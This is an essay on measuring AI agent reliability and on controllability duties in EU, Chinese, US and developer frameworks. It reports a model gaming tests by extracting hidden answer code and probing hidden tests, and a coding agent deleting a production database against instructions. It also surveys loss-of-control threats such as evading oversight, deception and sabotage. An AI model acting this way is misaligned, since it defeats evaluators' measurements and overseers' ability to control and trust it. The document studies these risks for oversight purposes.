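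Developers have begun to publish repeated-success figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test built on real spreadsheets and reports. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it answered each of them correctly four times out of five. A buyer needs both the repeated-success figure and the average to tell whether the agent always fails those other questions or only sometimes does.

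Fault robustness is the ratio of accuracy with injected faults to accuracy without them, capped at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when tools fail scores 0.9, the same as one whose accuracy drops from 20% to 18%, because the metric doesn't reflect how accurate the agent was before the failures.

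For calibration, testers ask the agent how confident it is in each result and sort the $N$ results into $B$ bins by confidence. In bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ results, they compare the average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the actual success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

The sum is the expected calibration error. If an agent states 90% confidence on half of its tasks but succeeds on 70% of them, and states 60% on the rest and succeeds on 60%, the error is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.1$ and the score is 0.9. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all success-failure pairs in which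 the success had the higher confidence, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores about 0.5.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One of the two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent talks to customers and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 verified ones.

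Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the testers set its temperature to zero to reduce randomness in its word choice. Runs still differed, because small rounding differences on the servers can change a word and everything after it. The testers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They changed data formats too, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

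Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare cases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a task in more ways and does not always use the same one.

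Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Newer models are therefore better at estimating their overall success rate but not much better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Recent leading models also broke fewer of the testers' rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. A refund gate helps an airline here, because conventional software can check an amount.

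Most models did well when tools failed or formats changed, but several lost accuracy when a user phrased the request differently. Models may have handled tool failures well partly because the test was easy. The testers injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. All three retries fail for $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of the faults, so an agent would receive an error on about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would receive no errors about four times out of five.

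The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and another set might give different results. Running agents at zero temperature may make them look more consistent than they are in real use. Dropping the faulty τ-bench tasks raised the predictability and safety scores of almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident. Some of the unreliability measured on other benchmarks may therefore be due to errors in the tasks.

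Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability comes free with capability by pointing out that no current agent comes near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, since it would be consistent by definition and could be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty every time. Evidence from newer models supports their point about current agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities.

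### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score, which combines compliance $S_{\text{comp}}$ with harm severity $S_{\text{harm}}$:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

The first bracket is the share of tasks with a violation. The second is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their product is the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which is the usual definition of risk.

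Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of the average because an average would hide the worst violations, which are rare. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of conversations and does something catastrophic in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower the overall score by 0.0025, and a slight improvement in how the agent copes with typos would offset that. At 2,000 conversations a day, the airline would have 20 catastrophes daily. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that no gain elsewhere can compensate for any deterioration in it.

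The same reasoning counts against the safety score itself. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, since $0.04 \times 0.25$ is also 0.01. An airline should much prefer the second agent, but it can tell the two apart only from the number of violations at each severity level, which the study also reports for τ-bench.

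For the protection of data, this method has a clear advantage over a record of use because it can find disclosures that no passenger would have noticed or reported. The rules for τ-bench forbid the agent to reveal another customer's personal data or to open an account without proper identification, and a language model acting as judge reads the whole transcript of each run. But 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 conversations, so even if the judge found no disclosures, the true rate could still be about 2%, by the same bound as for failure-free refunds. The judge, GPT-4o, is also older than most of the models it judged and can miss a violation.

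### What a safety integrity level would require

To illustrate the safety dimension, Rabanser and colleagues cite the strictest level in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, safety integrity level (SIL) 4, as requiring a probability of dangerous failure below $10^{-5}$. The standard's own bands are different. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reproduces them:

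| Level | Failures per demand, if demands come less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands come more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

For rare demands, the paper's $10^{-5}$ is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band, ten times stricter than the $10^{-4}$ that the standard requires. Lundteigen writes that engineers consider any value below that limit unrealistic and redesign the system if a calculation shows that one is needed.

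A level applies to a single safety function, not a whole system, so the stop command of the airline's agent could be rated SIL 2 but the agent itself could not. If supervisors use that command twice a month, it faces more than one demand a year and falls in the right-hand column. Even SIL 1 would then require fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years.

Testers also cannot establish a level by measuring failures alone. According to Lundteigen, calculated failure probabilities do not cover every type of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions. The level therefore also sets requirements for hardware design, programming methods and working procedures, which get stricter as the level rises. She reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting AI in safety functions at all. Her reasons are that developers specify an AI system's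 behaviour only implicitly, through training data, and that nobody can review it line by line. Functional safety engineers, whose practice inspired the Princeton metrics, would therefore not accept good scores on them as sufficient. They would also want to know how developers built the system.

### The same model at 50% and at 80%

An agent's apparent reliability also depends on the length of the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates with new measurements, expresses this as a time horizon. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is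 the length at which it has a predicted 80% chance. Both horizons describe the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work alone.

The task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time can differ widely. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A user who wanted an 80% success rate instead of 50% thus had to give the model tasks less than a fifth as long.

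METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but the shape of the curve gives a rough idea of it. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length $t$, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. With the two GPT-5 figures, $\beta$ comes out at about 0.81. The 90% horizon is then about nine minutes, and the 99% horizon about half a minute. These numbers are only an illustration. METR explains that it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks or a different choice of method would change the answer considerably.

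More recent pairs of values are hard to use. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's first set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set and found that the new values mostly lay within the earlier margins of error. Since May, however, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test were also getting harder to measure.

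METR's work seems to contradict the Princeton finding that reliability barely improves, but much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "reliability". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In that paper, a model becomes more reliable when it succeeds more often on tasks of a given length. Princeton's measure of outcome consistency can fall while that happens. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50%, it has become much more capable, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 0.36 to zero.

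METR's data contain both patterns. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be at least about 0.67, because the tasks it always passed or always failed each score 1. A user could delegate the tasks it always passed with some confidence, provided that someone had already run them often enough to identify them.

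People disagree about how far these results apply to ordinary work. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, because each has a clear goal that software can check, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its internal use show an 80% horizon that is much shorter, and grew far more slowly between June and October 2026, than METR's trend implies. An airline should trust repeated runs on its own past conversations more than either METR's or OpenAI's figures.

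### From reliability to control

Reliability contributes to control mainly by reducing how often people have to intervene. If staff spend four minutes reading each handover, an agent that hands over 10% of the airline's conversations takes up more than 13 hours of staff time a day, while one that hands over 1% takes up 80 minutes. A handover procedure that no airline could staff at the higher rate becomes practical at the lower one, so staff can also supervise a more reliable agent better when it does fail.

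Some failures also give nobody a reason to intervene. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. A perfect stop command would not have helped him, because the conversation would have looked normal to a supervisor who did not have the policy at hand. Repeated tests with questions about bereavement fares might have revealed the wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues claim that their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind several other well-known failures, including one in which a coding agent deleted a production database against instructions. This claim is plausible but rests on hindsight, because they matched metrics to known failures without running the tests on those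 agents.

Of the twelve metrics, discrimination probably matters most to a supervisor. Suppose 100 of the day's 2,000 conversations go wrong and the staff have time to read 100. Reading the 100 with the lowest confidence will turn up all the failures if the agent's confidence separates successes from failures perfectly, but only about five if it carries no information. On τ-bench, which simulates this kind of work, most models' confidence was no better than chance for picking out failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The testers also asked for confidence after the agent had finished, whereas an airline would have to ask while the refund was still awaiting approval.

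None of the twelve metrics measures whether an agent stops when a person tells it to. Rabanser and colleagues list when a monitor should pause or shut down an agent as a problem for future research. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend. Such an agent might even score better than an honest one, since it would pursue the wrong goal in the same way every time.

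METR ran into a version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. If evaluators miss the cheating, they record a success, so a model that cheats every time looks perfectly consistent.

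The Princeton study also deliberately excludes adversarial attacks and covers only natural variation and accidental faults. This limits the argument that reliability reduces the need for control, because the failures that reliability removes may be the ones supervisors already catch.

For example, suppose the airline's agent has 1,000 serious failures in 100,000 conversations. Of these, 900 are ordinary slips, such as a wrong amount, and supervisors miss 1% of them, or nine. Fraudsters who have learned how to make a convincing request cause the other 100, and supervisors miss 90 of those, so 99 failures do harm. If a better model makes a tenth as many ordinary slips, supervisors miss about one of them, but they still miss the same 90 frauds. Total failures fall from 1,000 to 190, but harmful failures fall only from 99 to 91. A reliability test without attackers would record the fall in slips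 from 900 to 90 but would not measure the fraud.

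## The regulators' view: controllability as a legal duty

A supplier can decline to test a system's stop command, and a buyer who still wants the system has little leverage. Legislators can change this by making controllability a legal duty. They then have to specify who is responsible, because otherwise the company that built the system, the organisation that runs it and the employee at the console can blame one another when nobody stops it in time.

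The most detailed duties are in the EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article in a directory of law firms, describes the two main groups of high-risk systems. One covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement. The other covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

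An airline's AI customer-service agent does not obviously belong to either group. The airline has to tell passengers they are talking to an AI system, but the Act probably does not require anyone to give the agent's supervisors a pause button. If the same airline bought a tool to rank applicants for cabin-crew jobs, the tool would normally be high-risk and the full set of duties would apply. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much the system influences a decision, so the tool can still be high-risk even if a recruiter formally decides.

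### What people must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes from that year's amendments. Under the article, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It lists what the people in charge must be able to do, which looks like this for the recruitment tool:

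| Ability under Article 14 | What it means for a recruiter | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that the tool has seen few applicants who changed careers | Whether she notices a fault that testers have planted |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She also reads applications with low scores | How often she accepts a ranking that testers have deliberately spoiled |
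| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank | Whether she can explain a sample of scores |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She shortlists someone whom the tool rejected | Whether her choice survives the tool's next run |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts it before it sends rejection letters | How many letters go out after the command |

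The right-hand column is only an illustration, because Article 14 prescribes no tests. When police or others use AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is the article's only numerical requirement, and EU or national lawmakers can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

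The last two rows resemble the engineering view in ISO/IEC TS 8200, in which a controller moves a system into a chosen state. TS 8200 also accepts another program as the controller, but Article 14 is about oversight by natural persons. A program that pauses the recruitment tool whenever its scores look odd may reduce the risk, but the provider still has to enable a person to oversee the tool.

The Act also leaves "safe state" undefined, so, as under TS 8200, somebody has to decide whose unwanted consequences count. If the recruiter stops the tool after it has sent 400 of 1,000 rejection letters, the software halts cleanly. But some of the 400 applicants may already have accepted other jobs, and the power to "reverse" an output does little for them.

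The duty is flexible in two ways. Providers have to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and they may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both lifts and exam marking, but it also lets a provider argue that a stop button is disproportionate for its product, or that the deployer should have arranged one.

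Article 14 also has a narrow purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That clearly covers a tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, but if a tool wastes the airline's money by shortlisting unsuitable people, the loss is mostly for the airline to deal with.

### The deployer's part, and the separate duty to perform well

Under Article 26, the airline, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. Authority matters because a recruiter who understands the tool but needs a director's permission to override it cannot oversee it as the Act requires. The Act leaves open the empirical question of whether trained people with full authority actually catch errors.

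The airline must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This form of control requires no special software, but the airline needs a way to recruit without the tool. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately from oversight. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of each and maintain it throughout the system's life. A robust system withstands errors and faults as far as possible, and providers can use backups or fail-safe plans for this. Cybersecurity also requires the system to withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance.

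A recruitment tool that nobody can override breaches Article 14 even if its rankings are excellent, so good reliability scores cannot legally replace a working control. The line between reliability and control is less clear for fail-safe plans. A tool that halts by itself when its database fails enters the same stopped state that a recruiter must be able to trigger, so one test report could serve as evidence for both Article 14 and Article 15.

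A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. According to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, a round-up on the legal news site Mondaq, Italy has gone further with a decree that introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems. The decree took effect on 30 September 2026, more than a year ahead of the EU's own oversight duties.

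### Fixed dates, unfinished standards

The EU has postponed those duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500 points out that legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

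The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although special rules apply to public authorities. An airline that installs its recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore go on using it without a stop button. Suppliers replace the underlying model every few months, so it may matter a great deal whether this counts as a significant change in design.

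Providers can comply without following any standard. But if they follow a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that they meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply. The Commission has requested separate standards for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

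CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Council of the EU gives August 2026 as the new one. By then most of the work was still unfinished. A briefing updated on 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), counts one published harmonised standard and describes the rest as under development. (It also puts the extended deadline in August 2025, probably a slip, since the Commission renewed its request only in June of that year.)

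The published standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin of 2 December from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers the same subject. A provider can therefore rely on this presumption for its management procedures, but no harmonised standard yet covers its stop button.

The drafts that bear most directly on control had reached these stages:

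| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry (a formal round of comments and voting) from 28 May 2026; planned publication 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; planned publication 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered as a project on 4 August 2026 |

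Robustness is furthest behind, partly because the committee reorganised the work. In February, it still planned one document for logging, transparency and oversight and another for accuracy and robustness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In August, the German standards body DIN listed accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as a new Part 5. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own non-binding guide to robustness, which refers readers to the old combined draft.

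CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure by allowing a draft to be published without a formal vote if the enquiry is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version. A standard may therefore be published with a vague stop requirement even if an expert objected to it during the enquiry.

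The shortcut does not guarantee quick publication. EN 18286 failed its first enquiry, which closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and the European Parliament's briefing gives October as its publication date. If the human oversight standard also took nine months from the end of the German comment period, it would be published in July 2027, leaving providers about five months to apply it.

### What the drafts contain

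The draft on human oversight in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) costs at least €105.20, but its contents list is free. One heading covers the "reaction timeframe", another covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and a third covers overload and conflict. These headings suggest that providers will have to compare how fast a system does harm with how fast a person can react. It is not clear from the headings what a provider must do when the person is too slow.

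The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For the recruitment tool, a recruiter might review last month's rejections, look at a case when the software flags it, or watch every ranking as it appears. Retrospective review takes the least effort, but it comes too late for an applicant already rejected.

The draft then has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. The separation is useful because these actions need different software. The recruiter can disregard a ranking just by ignoring it, but to reverse one she needs a record of what the tool did and a way to undo it. Only the heading on automation bias mentions testing. The clauses on intervention may well contain tests, but the headings don't show whether a provider would have to test the stop button a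 set number of times or under load.

More of the logging draft is public. In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a stop command with no effect would count as an event, although not every event has to be logged. For traceability, a provider or an authority should be able to check from the logs that the system was the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. When a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must make sure the logs last until people can identify and attribute the harm. This requirement would suit disclosures of personal data, which may come to light months later.

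The logs in the same draft are meant to protect people, because it defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, and a threat to the AI system itself is a hazard only if it is a source of harm. A duplicate refund would usually not count as harm, but showing one person's application to another could, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

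Of the drafts, the one on cybersecurity covers testing in the most detail. The contents list of CEN's *Artificial intelligence* includes a clause on verification, which covers tests with poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, as well as red-team exercises (in which testers play the attackers) and acceptance criteria. The reliability tests did not include such attackers. The draft also uses "control" in another sense. It covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack, and for poisoned models "control" means limiting the impact.

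The draft does not replace the requirements on human oversight, so a system that resists every attack in the test plan may still lack a stop button. It also leaves out conventional IT security and concentrates on unauthorised third parties. Ordinary security standards apply, for example, when a thief logs in with a recruiter's stolen password. An AI system that exceeds its permissions without any outsider's help fits poorly into the draft, because there is no attacker to defend against.

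Few outsiders can check the details of EU AI standards while there is still time to change them, because committee work is confidential and most drafts cost money. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published 27 November 2026).

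### General-purpose models: losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside chatbots and agents. The most capable ones count as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes this for any model that took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

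To show compliance, providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

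Loss of control under the Code differs from the out-of-control state in TS 8200. An airline's agent enters that state when it loses its command link, even though the model's developer can still shut the model down. The Code is aimed at larger failures and lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Its definition of control also includes the ability to modify a model, which TS 8200 does not single out, so a developer that can switch a model off but cannot train a dangerous behavior out of it has lost part of its control.

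For each risk, signatories first describe scenarios in which it could lead to harm, then collect evidence, including model evaluations that meet at least the state of the art. For loss of control, relevant capabilities include evading human oversight and automating AI research. Signatories also have to consider the model's tendencies, such as pursuing goals against instructions, and its circumstances, such as its tools and how closely people watch it. A good assessment would therefore distinguish a model that could evade oversight but never tries from one that tries but always fails.

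Signatories compare the results with measurable risk tiers that they defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before continuing, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. They report their reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. Because each company chooses its own tiers, two developers could get the same evaluation results and make opposite decisions about a release, even if both follow their own criteria.

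Someone inside the company must also be responsible. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, analyses the four roles that signatories have to assign: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. More than a year after the Code appeared, the report found that the measure on allocating these roles needed clarification more than the measures on resources and risk culture did. If a company merges the roles, the same executive could decide on a release and certify that the decision was sound.

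Signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined. The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Enforcement has begun nevertheless. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including by fines, since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also require a provider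 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives a public authority some control over a model, but it depends on the provider to carry out the order.

### China: controllable by whom?

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, is guidance, not law. Chinese cybersecurity and research bodies wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It adds to the 2024 edition the principle that AI applications should be trustworthy and that people should prevent loss of control. Under this principle, AI should always remain under human control, including in extreme cases where losing control could threaten human survival. The framework is close to the European Code on this point.

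But "controllable" has a wider meaning in Chinese policy. The National Security Law of 2015 requires the state to make core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data "secure and controllable". This includes independence from foreign suppliers who could cut off access, and the framework's 2024 edition listed export restrictions on chips and software among the risks to AI. The term also covers control over content, since China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to uphold socialist core values and prevent output that could undermine state power.

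An airline's agent could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still not be controllable in the Chinese sense, for example because it runs on an American model or discusses forbidden political topics. The engineering definition does not resolve this difference, because it requires an authorised controller but does not specify who authorises them. A command that lets a censor cut off a conversation meets the definition, and so does one that lets a supervisor stop a wrong refund. Someone who reads that a Chinese system is "controllable" still needs to know who can intervene and on whose behalf.

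### The United States: voluntary guidance and duties to report

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats control as part of safety. Its practical approaches to safety include the ability to shut down or modify a system, or have people intervene, when the system departs from its intended behaviour. Under the framework, organisations should also have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate such a system, and assign responsibility for using them. NIST suggests response times to failures as one measure of safety, which would cover how long a stop takes, but it sets no limit. The framework is voluntary, so skipping this part does not in itself break any federal rule.

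California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way such a catastrophe could happen.

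The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Article 14 has no equivalent, because it concerns systems in use after a provider has put them on the market or into service. The Californian duty may matter more for a developer that uses its own unreleased models to write code and run experiments.

SB 53 does not require a shutdown mechanism. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead requires developers to disclose their plans, follow them and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the law does not define "loss of control". A developer that could not stop a model for six hours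 might not have to report this if nobody was hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### No pass mark, and few methods of proof

None of these texts sets a numerical level of controllability. Functional-safety engineers work to set failure rates for each safety integrity level, but no regulator has specified how often a stop command for AI may fail or how long it may take.

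A single required reaction time would be too strict for some AI systems and dangerously loose for others. A lift, a credit-scoring system and a recruitment tool need to react at different speeds, and stopping means something different for each. Providers might also concentrate on how fast the stop button works and neglect whether anyone understands the output well enough to know when to press it.

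These reasons count against setting one number for all AI systems, but they apply less to a number for one function in one kind of product. Suppose a standard for recruitment software required the stop command to prevent further letters in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. Using the same bound as for failure-free refunds, a provider would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show this, and an automatic test could complete them within a day. Recruiters' ability to interpret a score is much harder to measure, so a standard could reasonably set a figure for stopping and leave interpretation to judgement.

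Methods for proving compliance are almost as scarce. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but Article 14 has no such provision for human oversight. For most uses listed in Annex III, providers assess their own conformity without an outside body. Even if a provider measures how often its stop command fails, Article 14 sets no maximum failure rate against which an authority could judge the result.

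## The developers' view: thresholds, safeguards and authorised scope

The companies that build the most capable models choose their own thresholds and safeguards, even under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from what a model could do and add safeguards as its capabilities grow, whereas standards engineers start from the controls that a system needs.

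The developers' frameworks also deal with much larger harms than a wrong refund. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, is about catastrophic risks such as existential threats. Very little in it applies to an airline whose agent shows one passenger's itinerary to another.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or help people do, that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has four thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out serious sabotage, especially inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. The fourth covers AI that automates research.

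Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI grows ninefold. Doubling the rate packs two such years into one:

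$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes the company's definitions, under which a "high" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "critical" capability opens up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with a high capability. For a critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development.

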